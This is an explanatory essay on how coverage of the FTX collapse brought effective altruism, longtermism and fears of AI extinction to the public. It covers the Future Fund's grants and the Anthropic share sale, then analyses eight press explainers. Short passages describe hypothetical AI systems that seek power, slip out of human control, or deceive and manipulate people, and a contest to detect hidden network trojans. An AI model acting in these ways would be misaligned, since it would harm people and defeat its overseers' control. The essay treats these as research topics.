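# How coverage of the FTX collapse introduced AI existential risk to the public

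## What did a failed crypto exchange have to do with AI?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies such as bitcoin. It failed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was by then one of the best-known donors to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people believe that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Reporters covering the collapse had to explain where he had been sending his money, so readers came across the movement, its ideas about the far future and its fear of AI in the same articles that reported the missing billions of dollars.

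Bankman-Fried ran the fraud through two companies he presented as separate. FTX held customers' deposits, and Alameda Research, a trading fund he had also founded, bet on cryptocurrencies. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from company assets while he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda. He had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts, and he spent the money on investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive at the same time (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). A jury found him guilty on seven counts of fraud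 and conspiracy in November 2023, and a Manhattan judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024 (DW, 2024, *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*). The judge found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing partly that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) that the judges held he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices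 To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and acts on them. It began in the late 2000s and is best known for comparing charities by what they achieve per dollar. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, gives the standard example. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in countries like the US and UK are typically willing to spend over $1 million to save a life. The same money therefore saves about 180 times as many lives when spent on bednets in poor countries.

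Effective altruists compare careers in the same way. Someone with a talent for making money may do more good by "earning to give", which means taking lucrative work to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried settled on this plan at 20, according to the launch announcement of the FTX Future Fund, which he and his colleagues financed in 2022 to make grants for long-term causes. About a month before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* said he had founded FTX expressly to build wealth and give away 99% of it.

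Many effective altruists have only ever donated to global health or animal welfare. The connection to AI comes through longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is *a* key moral priority of our time. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, coined the word in 2017, as Steele recounted in *'Longtermism'* (2022). In *Longtermism*, the Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes this view from "strong longtermism", which holds that influencing the long-term future is *the* key priority. Someone who holds the milder view can consistently keep giving most of their money to bednets, which a strong longtermist will find much harder to justify.

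### From longtermism to AI

The reasoning that leads from there to AI has five steps:

1. Future people count morally, as present people do.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. Human extinction would prevent all of their lives, so preventing it matters more than almost anything else.
4. People alive now can change how likely extinction is.
5. Advanced AI is one of the likeliest causes of extinction, so work to make it safe is among the best uses of money.

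Longtermists defend the claim about future people by arguing that the date of a harm should not affect how bad it is. If welfare lost moral weight at 3% a year, the way economists often discount future money, a death 500 years from now would count for less than one two-millionth of a death today, which hardly anyone would accept on reflection. MacAskill makes the point in a newspaper essay by asking readers to imagine that they will live the life of every future person. How much carbon dioxide would they want people to emit today, and how careful would they want people to be with technologies that could destroy their future?

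The argument rests mainly on how many people could live in the future. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If humanity lasted for 1% of that time, with ten billion births a century (a little under the present rate), about a quadrillion people would be born, or roughly 10,000 for every person who has ever lived. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save a billion lives in expectation (a quadrillion lives multiplied by one in a million). A donor who spent a billion dollars on bednets, at $5,500 per life saved, would save about 180,000. Bankman-Fried talked in these terms, saying in a 2022 interview quoted by MIT Technology Review, "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born."

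The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. A bednet charity can at least count nets and check child mortality. MIT Technology Review similarly observed that accountability is much harder for longtermist causes. If the work has no effect or backfires, the calculation no longer yields a billion lives saved. Some philosophers also object to the third step. They argue that a life that never begins is not a loss comparable to a death, because nobody suffers it, so they would leave the quadrillion lives out of the calculation.

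Longtermists usually speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The definition covers some outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* lists several dangers: authoritarians who use surveillance and AI to make their ideology permanent, AI systems that seek power for themselves, biological weapons and all-out nuclear war. He counts climate change as an existential threat only in an extreme form in which agriculture fails.

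The leading AI companies aim to build systems that match or surpass people at every task. Many of those who worry about this expect progress to continue to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. *Effective altruism in depth* presents the danger as people losing control of such systems and ending up with as little say over their own future as chimpanzees have over theirs. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious. If engineers cannot reliably give a system the aims they intend, and the system is better than they are at planning, persuasion and science, they may be unable to correct it once its aims conflict with theirs. Researchers call the task of giving AI the intended aims the alignment problem. The same introduction adds the usual effective altruist reason for choosing this cause over others, which is that few people work on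 it. It puts the number at a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who work on making AI more powerful.

AI safety broadly means work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, and in the coverage of 2022 it usually meant preventing extinction. AI ethics deals with the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. The two fields overlap in principle, but by 2022 some of their leading figures were openly at odds. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good requires working on artificial general intelligence. She compared it to looking for an excuse to think about science fiction instead of real people and current injustices. Her objection is mainly about priorities, so it could be right even if the risk of extinction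 were real, although calling the scenario science fiction clearly suggests that she thinks the risk is small.

People can also fear AI without accepting longtermism. If AI killed everyone in the next few decades, the dead would include some eight billion people who are alive now, or their children. A 1% chance of that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which can alarm someone who gives no weight to the year 3000. Such a person needs to believe that the danger is near and reasonably likely. Longtermism matters to those who think the probability is tiny, or the date far off, but still want to make AI safety a priority. A longtermist can also doubt the AI scenario and worry about engineered pandemics instead. Bankman-Fried came to fear AI through longtermism, and newspaper readers who met the two ideas together had no particular reason to notice that a person can hold one without the other.

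### The Future Fund and the order of events

The Future Fund made grants based on these ideas. It announced itself on 28 February 2022, in a message that the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced, and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. When a reader asked how economic growth compared with specific existential risks, the fund's team replied that it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks, and named AI and biology. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, but Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, three of his senior colleagues at FTX and Alameda, also made major contributions.

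MacAskill, the philosopher who had named longtermism and spent the summer of 2022 explaining it to the press, was on the fund's team and so was helping to give away FTX money. A reporter who looked into Bankman-Fried's giving would therefore come across longtermism almost immediately. When the exchange began to fail, MacAskill and the rest of the team quit. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Reynolds, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), dates the letter to Thursday 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy.

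| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund launches. |
| August 2022 | MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, with what Steele calls a "barrage" of media coverage. |
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's team resigns. |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. |
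| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it. |

FTX filed for bankruptcy only 19 days before ChatGPT was released, which makes the effects of the two events hard to tell apart. This is less of a problem for news articles, because those published before 30 November 2022 cannot be responses to ChatGPT, and their readers had never used it. Changes in public opinion are harder to attribute, because a survey from the spring of 2023 would reflect both events, along with the open letter and whatever else people had read about AI in the meantime. The two events may also have had opposite effects. A fraud by a prominent donor might make people distrust the cause he funded, while a chatbot that wrote fluent essays might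 make the same cause seem less far-fetched. A poll that showed no change would be compatible with both effects or with neither.

The trial makes the effect of FTX coverage even harder to isolate, because it brought FTX back into the news in the autumn of 2023, when heads of government were already discussing AI risk. Surveys that ask about effective altruism or FTX by name are more useful for this purpose than general questions about AI. Comparisons between people who knew of FTX's connection to AI and people who did not are better still, although those who knew probably followed the news more closely and may already have held different views of AI.

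## How much FTX money went to AI safety, and what did it pay for?

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the number in a warning that AI safety teams might lose their funding. The article listed the two main parts of the sum as $500 million that went to Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety.

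Alameda invested $500 million of the $530 million, about 94%, in shares of Anthropic, a company building AI. Only the remaining $30 million or so was grants, which went to some 70 recipients and averaged roughly $400,000 each. A reader who thought FTX had given the full $530 million to AI safety would have overestimated its gifts almost eighteenfold.

### The Anthropic shares

In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round, with $500 million (86%) coming from Alameda. Most of Anthropic's founding team had left OpenAI to start the company, which Kahn said wanted both to build powerful models and to work out how to stop them running amok.

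Whether the $500 million investment counts as money for AI safety depends on one's view of Anthropic. Its staff do safety research, and an investor who trusted Anthropic more than its competitors could see the purchase as a way of making the field safer. But the money also helps pay for training more powerful models, and someone who believes that AI companies are the main source of the danger would see that as harmful to safety. Either way, an investor, unlike a donor, gets shares that may rise in value, so it makes sense to leave the investment out of any total for donations.

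In the bankruptcy, it mattered a great deal whether FTX's money had been a grant or an investment. A grant leaves the bankruptcy estate (the managers and lawyers who gather a failed company's assets to repay its creditors) with nothing to sell, so they can only ask for the money back. Anthropic could keep the money it had received because the estate owned just under 8% of the company, a stake it could sell.

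A Delaware bankruptcy judge gave the estate permission to sell the shares in February 2024. In March, the estate agreed to sell about 29.5 million of them for $884 million. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. By the end of May, the estate had found buyers for the remaining 15 million or so, for about $452 million. According to its court filings, both lots sold for about $30 a share, for a total of about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what Alameda had paid.

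That profit, about $840 million, went towards repaying creditors. It is good evidence for Bankman-Fried's claim that some of his investments were sound, although the appeals court held that this was no defence to taking the money.

### The Future Fund's totals

Articles about the Future Fund gave several totals for its giving to all causes, and most of the differences come from the date and from who had approved the grants. In the *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead and colleagues counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund had three ways of choosing them:

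- **Staff grants.** The fund's own staff found and approved 25 grants and investments, worth about $73 million.
- **An open call.** More than 1,700 people and organisations applied within three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them (4%), at a cost of about $27 million.
- **Regranting.** The fund gave more than 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. Staff screened their choices for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors had made 168 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $31 million.

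Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher had already published a fuller version of these figures in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). It reported that the $160 million covered only what the fund's staff had committed and that regrantors had promised another $50 million or more, for a total of about $210 million. This fits the figures from June, when staff grants and the open call came to $100 million and the fund expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon.

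Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* gave a third total, "over $190 million" since February, without a breakdown. Someone may have combined figures from different dates, since the $160 million from September and the $31 million of regrants from June add up to $191 million. This is a guess, but the total is hard to explain otherwise because it is lower than what the fund had already reached by September.

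| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $132 million | June 2022 | All Future Fund grants and investments, including $20 million for AI |
| $160 million | 1 September 2022 | Future Fund commitments by staff, without regrants |
| Over $190 million | November 2022 | Future Fund giving, with no breakdown |
| $210 million | 1 September 2022 | Future Fund commitments by staff and regrantors |
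| Over $530 million | December 2022 | AI organisations only, including $500 million for Anthropic shares |

All of these totals include promises as well as payments, so recipients received less than the headlines suggested. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had declined the offer after checking the donor and that the organisation never received any money. Other recipients expected their money in instalments. The news organisation ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, which was separate from the Future Fund, when it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold.

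AI received a smaller share of the Future Fund's money than the fund's reputation might suggest. By June, AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and investments but only $20 million of the $132 million, or 15%. Effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. The later press count of $30 million for AI safety is about 14% of the September total of $210 million, so AI's share seems to have changed little.

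Regrantors, outsiders to whom the fund delegated budgets, gave $11 million through 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund's staff made only one AI grant outside the open call, for $5 million. The regrantors' grants tended to be small, and many went to individual students and researchers.

This was still a lot of money for the field. Inside Philanthropy cited estimates by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that effective altruist donors had been giving about $420 million a year, with about 10% of it, or about $42 million, going to risks from AI. The Future Fund committed nearly half that amount to AI in its first four months.

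### What the grants paid for

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that later published the one-sentence statement on extinction, received $6.5 million in 2022, according to the bankruptcy estate. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers*, during Bankman-Fried's trial, that FTX was trying to recover a donation of that size. Another research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it intended to return the money.

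Neither organisation appears in *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public grant list from July 2022. The list is incomplete, but it gives the amounts and purposes of more than 100 grants and investments, which show what work the fund's supporters counted as AI safety.

Several grants dealt with how to supervise an AI system whose work is too difficult for people to check. Ought, a research organisation, received $5 million to develop Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The fund hoped this would help people supervise AI by checking the process it follows as well as its final answer. Gabriel Recchia at the University of Cambridge received $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to find flaws in arguments written by other models. He would then test whether the criticisms helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly.

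The Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for more theoretical work on alignment with students and collaborators. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks, or about $4,900 per student if every place was filled.

Some of this research also bears on present harms. Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, received $600,000 to study the risk that language models trained in a particular way would deceive or manipulate people. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reported that the fund had spent $6 million on safety problems with large language models, including misinformation. The grants therefore separated AI safety from AI ethics less clearly than public arguments between the two fields did.

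The fund also paid for prizes at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. It gave $50,000 for a competition on detecting "trojans", which are hidden behaviours that a neural network shows only under particular conditions. For example, a network might label road signs correctly in every test but misread any sign with a certain sticker on it. Entrants had to work out whether a network had a trojan without knowing what would trigger it. Another $155,000 went to a contest in which researchers used human feedback to train AI systems to do tasks in Minecraft.

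A separate NeurIPS workshop on safety offered $100,000 in prizes for papers. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* allots half to the best papers and half to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Entrants for the second $50,000 had to discuss existing arguments about the risk or strategies to reduce it, so the money rewarded researchers for addressing a subject that many of their colleagues ignored.

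It is less clear who paid the $100,000 in prizes for workshop papers. The organisers did not name a funder in their announcement, and the fund's grant list links FTX to the trojan and Minecraft prizes but not to these. FTX was also not the only donor supporting such work at the conference. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the Center for AI Safety $1,433,000 for several projects, including prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS that year.

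### A prize for changing the fund's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would improve its beliefs about AI. Its team thought it "really possible" that its concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", that it should focus on AI even more, or that it was worrying about the wrong aspects of the problem. They strongly suspected at least one of these was true, and expected the answer to affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

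The main prizes concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund explained by describing a world where computer programs can do any job a human can do, for $25 an hour or less. It published three probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to move one of them to a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
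| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund offered a top prize of $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 prizes for the best new reference work on any of the questions and for the best critique of its position, even if neither changed the probabilities by much.

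The 15% figure is easy to misread because it is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead, who supplied the probabilities, also said that he spread the chance of AGI over the century, making each year near the start about twice as likely as each year near the end. That implies a roughly 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by 15% gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by then. A critic who won $500,000 by persuading the fund to lower the 15% to 7% would still have left it with an estimate of nearly 3%, which a longtermist would consider enormous.

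Beckstead called these numbers fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed models confirmed by strong evidence. They were his own judgements, which his colleagues and the fund's donors did not necessarily share. The contest was therefore a reasonable way to look for mistakes, but entrants had to persuade people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that AI was dangerous.

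The fund tried to deal with this by arranging for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant could receive $200,000. This was only a partial safeguard, because $200,000 was less than half of the smallest prize for changing a probability, and the fund acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions.

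FTX filed for bankruptcy six weeks before the 23 December deadline for entries, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

### Money for explaining AI risk

Some of the fund's grants were meant to introduce these ideas to the public. *ftx grants* lists $40,000 for two competitions to produce better public materials on existential risk from AI, $100,000 for introductory materials on AI safety, and $300,000 to help the author Brian Christian finish a book about human values and aligning AI with them. These three grants total $440,000, slightly less than the fund offered the ML Safety Scholars summer programme.

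Other grants covered AI along with related subjects. The fund gave $190,000 for student interns to write about AI safety, biosecurity and alternatives to meat for a technology publication, and $50,000 for a meeting between television writers and experts on future technology and existential risks. It also put $900,000 into prizes for blogs that would encourage public discussion of effective altruism and longtermism.

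## What did the explainers tell readers about AI risk?

Recipients of the Future Fund's grants for public materials on AI risk had only a few months to produce anything before the money stopped. In November and December 2022, reporters explained the subject instead, usually in a sentence or two partway through an article about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. They told readers that effective altruists feared AI might end humanity, but hardly ever gave a reason for thinking it could.

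Eight articles from those weeks show the pattern and one clear exception to it. Fortune published two, Kahn's article of 14 November on the charities that had lost FTX's money and newsletter of 15 November on what the collapse meant for AI research. Five more came out that month: The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*; Edward Ongweso Jr's *OK, WTF Is 'Longtermism'* in Vice; The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*; a Quartz article about earning to give and capitalism; and the Inside Philanthropy article that put the Future Fund's giving at over $190 million. Vox published Dylan Matthews's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* on 12 December 2022.

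The sample is hand-picked and contains only articles that explain effective altruism or longtermism at some length, so it cannot show how often ordinary news reports about FTX mentioned AI. They probably did so much less often. The sample includes nothing from the New York Times, the Washington Post, the New Yorker or The Economist, apart from a few sentences that other outlets quoted.

| Article | Where AI first appears | Alone or in a list | Reason for thinking AI dangerous | People quoted | Words that mark it as odd or speculative |
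|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, Fortune, 14 November | Past the midpoint | With new pathogens, nuclear war and asteroids | None | MacAskill, Moskovitz, charity leaders | "speculative future catastrophes" |
| Kahn, Fortune, 15 November | First sentence | Alone, and later in a list like the one above | Partial: AI may not do what people want | MacAskill | "running amok" |
| The New Republic, November | Third paragraph | Alone, just after nuclear war | None | MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, a critic within the field | "fretted", "Matrix-like" |
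| Vice, November | About a fifth of the way in | Alone, as an example of existential risk | None, only a definition of superintelligence | MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, Ellison, several critics | "alarmist", "rogue" |
| The Week, November | About halfway | With economic growth | None | Mostly other journalists | "rogue" |
| Inside Philanthropy, November | About two-fifths of the way in | With other causes, then with pathogens and nuclear war | None | MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive | "too conjectural" |
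| Quartz, late November | About halfway | Alone | None | MacAskill | "speculative worries", "rogue" |
| Vox, 12 December | Just over a quarter of the way in | With pandemics and bioterrorism | None | Bankman-Fried, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, critics | "the rise of the robots" |

None of the eight quotes anyone explaining why AI might be dangerous. The person they quote most is MacAskill, and mainly about the fraud.

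### The order of ideas

Most of the articles follow roughly the same order. They begin with the missing money and the generous founder who lost it. They then bring in effective altruism to explain his generosity and longtermism to explain what he funded. AI comes up after that, as an example of what longtermists worry about.

The sequence is easiest to see in The Week, which uses a question-and-answer format. It opens by saying that the collapse has discredited two philosophies. Under "What is effective altruism?" it describes MacAskill urging students to get rich and donate. Under "What is long-termism?" it takes a definition from Vice and a sentence from The Economist. That sentence lists economic growth and addressing the danger from "rogue artificial intelligence" as two of the causes longtermists support. The next section returns to Bankman-Fried. The article gives AI risk about ten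 of its roughly 700 words, and a reader new to the idea would reach them after learning that the people who held it were in disgrace.

The New Republic reaches AI sooner. Its first paragraph covers the lost fortune, and its second introduces effective altruism, including the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that a starving person far away has as strong a claim on our help as a drowning child nearby. The third lists the movement's main concerns as global health, factory farming and existential risks such as nuclear war, and adds that effective altruists have lately "fretted a lot" about AI. The New Republic explains Singer's argument in a sentence, so a reader could agree or disagree with it, but it doesn't explain the fear of AI.

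Other writers opened differently. Quartz began by praising the movement's aims, and Inside Philanthropy first mentioned AI as a budget item that received 10% of what effective altruist donors gave. But only Kahn's newsletter mentioned AI before the donor and his philosophy.

This order presents AI risk as one of Bankman-Fried's beliefs. A profile of a bankrupt financier might mention in the same way that he belonged to a small church, and nobody would expect the reporter to examine its doctrines. Bankman-Fried's belief in AI risk helps explain what he did with his money, whether or not the belief is true. So the articles gave readers little reason to ask whether AI was dangerous, and little information to help them answer.

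Reporters had a reasonable excuse for saying little about AI, since the news was that billions of dollars had disappeared, and the dangers of AI had nothing to do with where the money was. A short article may only have room for a clause on AI, but longer ones had room for more. Matthews's article in Vox was roughly 5,000 words long, and he used some of them to argue that other threats were serious. He pointed out that pandemic prevention was badly underfunded compared with climate change, and that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding nuclear security just before the war in Ukraine made a nuclear exchange more likely. He didn't make a similar case that AI was dangerous, although he thought effective altruists were right to fund work on it.

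Some coverage explained effective altruism without mentioning AI. In *Can Silicon Valley’s effective altruism help solve world’s biggest problems?*, the public radio station KCRW summarised the movement as the use of logic and data, and gave medical supplies for poor countries as its example. Bloomberg introduced a podcast on the movement by saying that Bankman-Fried had appeared to support causes from pandemic prevention to climate research. Listeners who stopped at these summaries would have learned that he gave to charity on unusual principles, but not that he feared AI.

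### What was missing from the argument

The case for working on AI safety depends on two claims, that extinction would be terrible and that AI might cause it. The explainers dealt mainly with the first. In Vice, Ongweso described longtermists as trying to secure the happiness of trillions of people who will be born only if humanity survives. Quartz explained that longtermists count everyone who would benefit from an action, including people not yet born. Both give a fair idea of why someone might care so much about extinction, but neither gives a reason to expect AI to cause it.

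To judge that, a reader would need to know that companies were trying to build systems more capable than people, and that researchers had no reliable way to give such systems the aims they intended. Vice defined superintelligence as AI that outpaces human thinking, which covers only part of the first point. A system that outthinks people could still be useful and obedient. Kahn came a little closer in his article of 14 November, where he wrote that powerful AI might try to eliminate humans "either by accident or purposefully". "By accident" allows for a danger without malice, but he did not explain how such an accident could happen.

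The articles counted future people and explained little else, so that calculation looked like the whole argument for worrying about AI. Readers who found it absurd to weigh trillions of unborn people against today's poor could reasonably have concluded that the fear of AI was absurd too. Quartz encouraged this by saying that, in the longtermist calculation, worries about rogue AI can outweigh "clear and present dangers like cholera or deforestation". That contrast holds only if AI endangers nobody alive now, but many people who feared AI thought it threatened living people too.

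Inside Philanthropy placed the danger much further in the future, doubting that ordinary donors would pay to prevent an AI takeover that "may or may not happen 500 years from now". The Future Fund estimated that artificial general intelligence was more likely than not by 2100. Its estimates may have been badly wrong, but they show that the fund was not spending its money on a problem for the 26th century. Ordinary donors might still decline to give if told of the earlier date, but asking them to help prevent a danger that could arrive in their lifetimes is quite different from asking them to worry about one 500 years away.

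Listing AI with other dangers had a more ambiguous effect. Kahn's article grouped it with pathogens that do not yet exist, nuclear war and asteroids, and called them all speculative. But nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas nobody had built an AI that could threaten humanity. Grouping them together obscured these differences, and might have made AI seem more serious or all the risks seem far-fetched. The Center for AI Safety later compared AI to nuclear war deliberately, to convey its seriousness, in a statement of May 2023.

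### The language of science fiction

"Speculative", the most common kind of warning in these articles, was a fair one, since the danger came from technology that did not exist.

"Rogue" is more misleading. It appears in Vice, Quartz and the sentence from The Economist that The Week quoted, and it suggests a machine that turns against its makers. The usual argument is about a system that competently pursues the aims its makers gave it by mistake. The New Republic went further by calling the dangers "Matrix-like", after the 1999 film in which machines imprison people in a simulated world. Readers who know the film will think of enslavement by hostile robots, which is easy to dismiss and isn't what AI safety researchers usually describe.

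Matthews blamed the movement for much of this. He argued in Vox that longtermism seems weird because its best-known proponents are philosophers, whose profession rewards them for following thought experiments to strange conclusions. His example was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who also wrote an influential book on superintelligence. Bostrom had argued in a paper that people who want to maximise total happiness should prioritise colonising the galaxy. Matthews called such work science fiction, as thought experiments often are, and warned against reading it as policy. He has a point, since reporters who needed a short description of longtermism would naturally choose its most memorable claims. But Matthews also joked about preventing "the rise of the robots", so even writers who weren't hostile to the movement made it sound strange.

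The explainers often mainly criticized billionaires, and used fear of future AI as an example of what rich people prefer to worry about. The New Republic argued that effective altruism avoided any cause that might offend its rich donors. It found five posts about economic inequality on the movement's online forum, compared with 39 about blockchain technology and 205 about the welfare of wild animals. Quartz similarly complained that earning to give lets people pursue vast wealth without questioning the economic system that produces it. The criticism of how rich people choose causes is legitimate, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

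Ongweso was the only hostile writer to reject the danger outright. In his Vice article, he quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that people who had missed the threat to their own fund could foresee larger ones. Ongweso ended the article by naming moral frameworks like longtermism as the real existential threats, "Not rogue superintelligent AIs". But he never explained why anyone thought superintelligent AI would be dangerous, so readers had no way to judge whether he was right to dismiss it.

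### Fortune on AI safety and AI ethics

Fortune published three quite different explanations of Bankman-Fried's giving in under 20 hours. Kahn's first article appeared on the evening of 14 November. At seven the next morning, Hoffower (2022) introduced effective altruism through earning to give, and that afternoon Kahn devoted his newsletter to the consequences for AI. How much a reader learned about AI risk therefore depended on which article they opened.

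Kahn opened the newsletter by claiming that the collapse of FTX was the week's biggest story in AI, so he had to explain the connection immediately. He started with the term "AI safety." It sounds uncontroversial, he wrote, and people might expect it to cover software that is racist or sexist or that helps someone commit genocide. He explained that researchers usually put those problems under AI ethics and use "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction. None of the other seven articles draws this distinction.

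Kahn then described the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. Many people in AI ethics would rather see money and talent go to threats from systems already in use than to hypothetical threats from technology that does not exist. Race and gender had made the division worse. Kahn wrote that the most prominent AI safety researchers were mostly white men, while AI ethics probably included more women and people of colour than other areas of AI research.

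An item further down the same newsletter shows why the ethics researchers felt they had the stronger claim. It describes a study of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. About 56% of the training images labelled "software developer" appeared to show white men, compared with 99% of the pictures the program produced when researchers asked for a software developer. Researchers could measure this harm in a product anyone could use, while AI safety researchers had no comparable measurement for extinction.

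Kahn thought the division was a mistake. He argued that research on stopping AI from being racist ought to help stop it from killing people, because both involve getting systems to do what we want. The Future Fund's grants for work on misinformation and manipulation suggest he was partly right. The overlap shrinks, though, as systems become more capable. Researchers can check a set of pictures for bias by counting the white men, but much of the work the fund supported was about supervising systems whose output people cannot check. A method that works for the pictures may be no use for those systems.

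Kahn also gave his own opinion of the danger, which the other explainers mostly avoided. Writing 15 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he doubted that AI capable of threatening civilisation was imminent, and he said he would hate to see AI safety take all the money. But he said he would also hate to be wrong and find that such AI existed and no resources had gone into avoiding catastrophe.

This is the reasoning behind insurance, and it doesn't depend on trillions of future people. It doesn't settle how much to spend, which is where the two fields disagreed, but readers can at least use it to think about the danger before they have decided whether it is real.

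The newsletter also reported that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and several of the investors who funded the laboratories, either were effective altruists or agreed that AI would be one of the most consequential technologies ever, leading either to a technological utopia or to human extinction. The other explainers attributed the fear to philosophers, donors and Silicon Valley celebrities. They would have read differently had they included the more surprising fact that some of the people building the technology shared it. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, since people may exaggerate the importance of their own work, but it makes the fear harder to dismiss as one cryptocurrency trader's personal interest.

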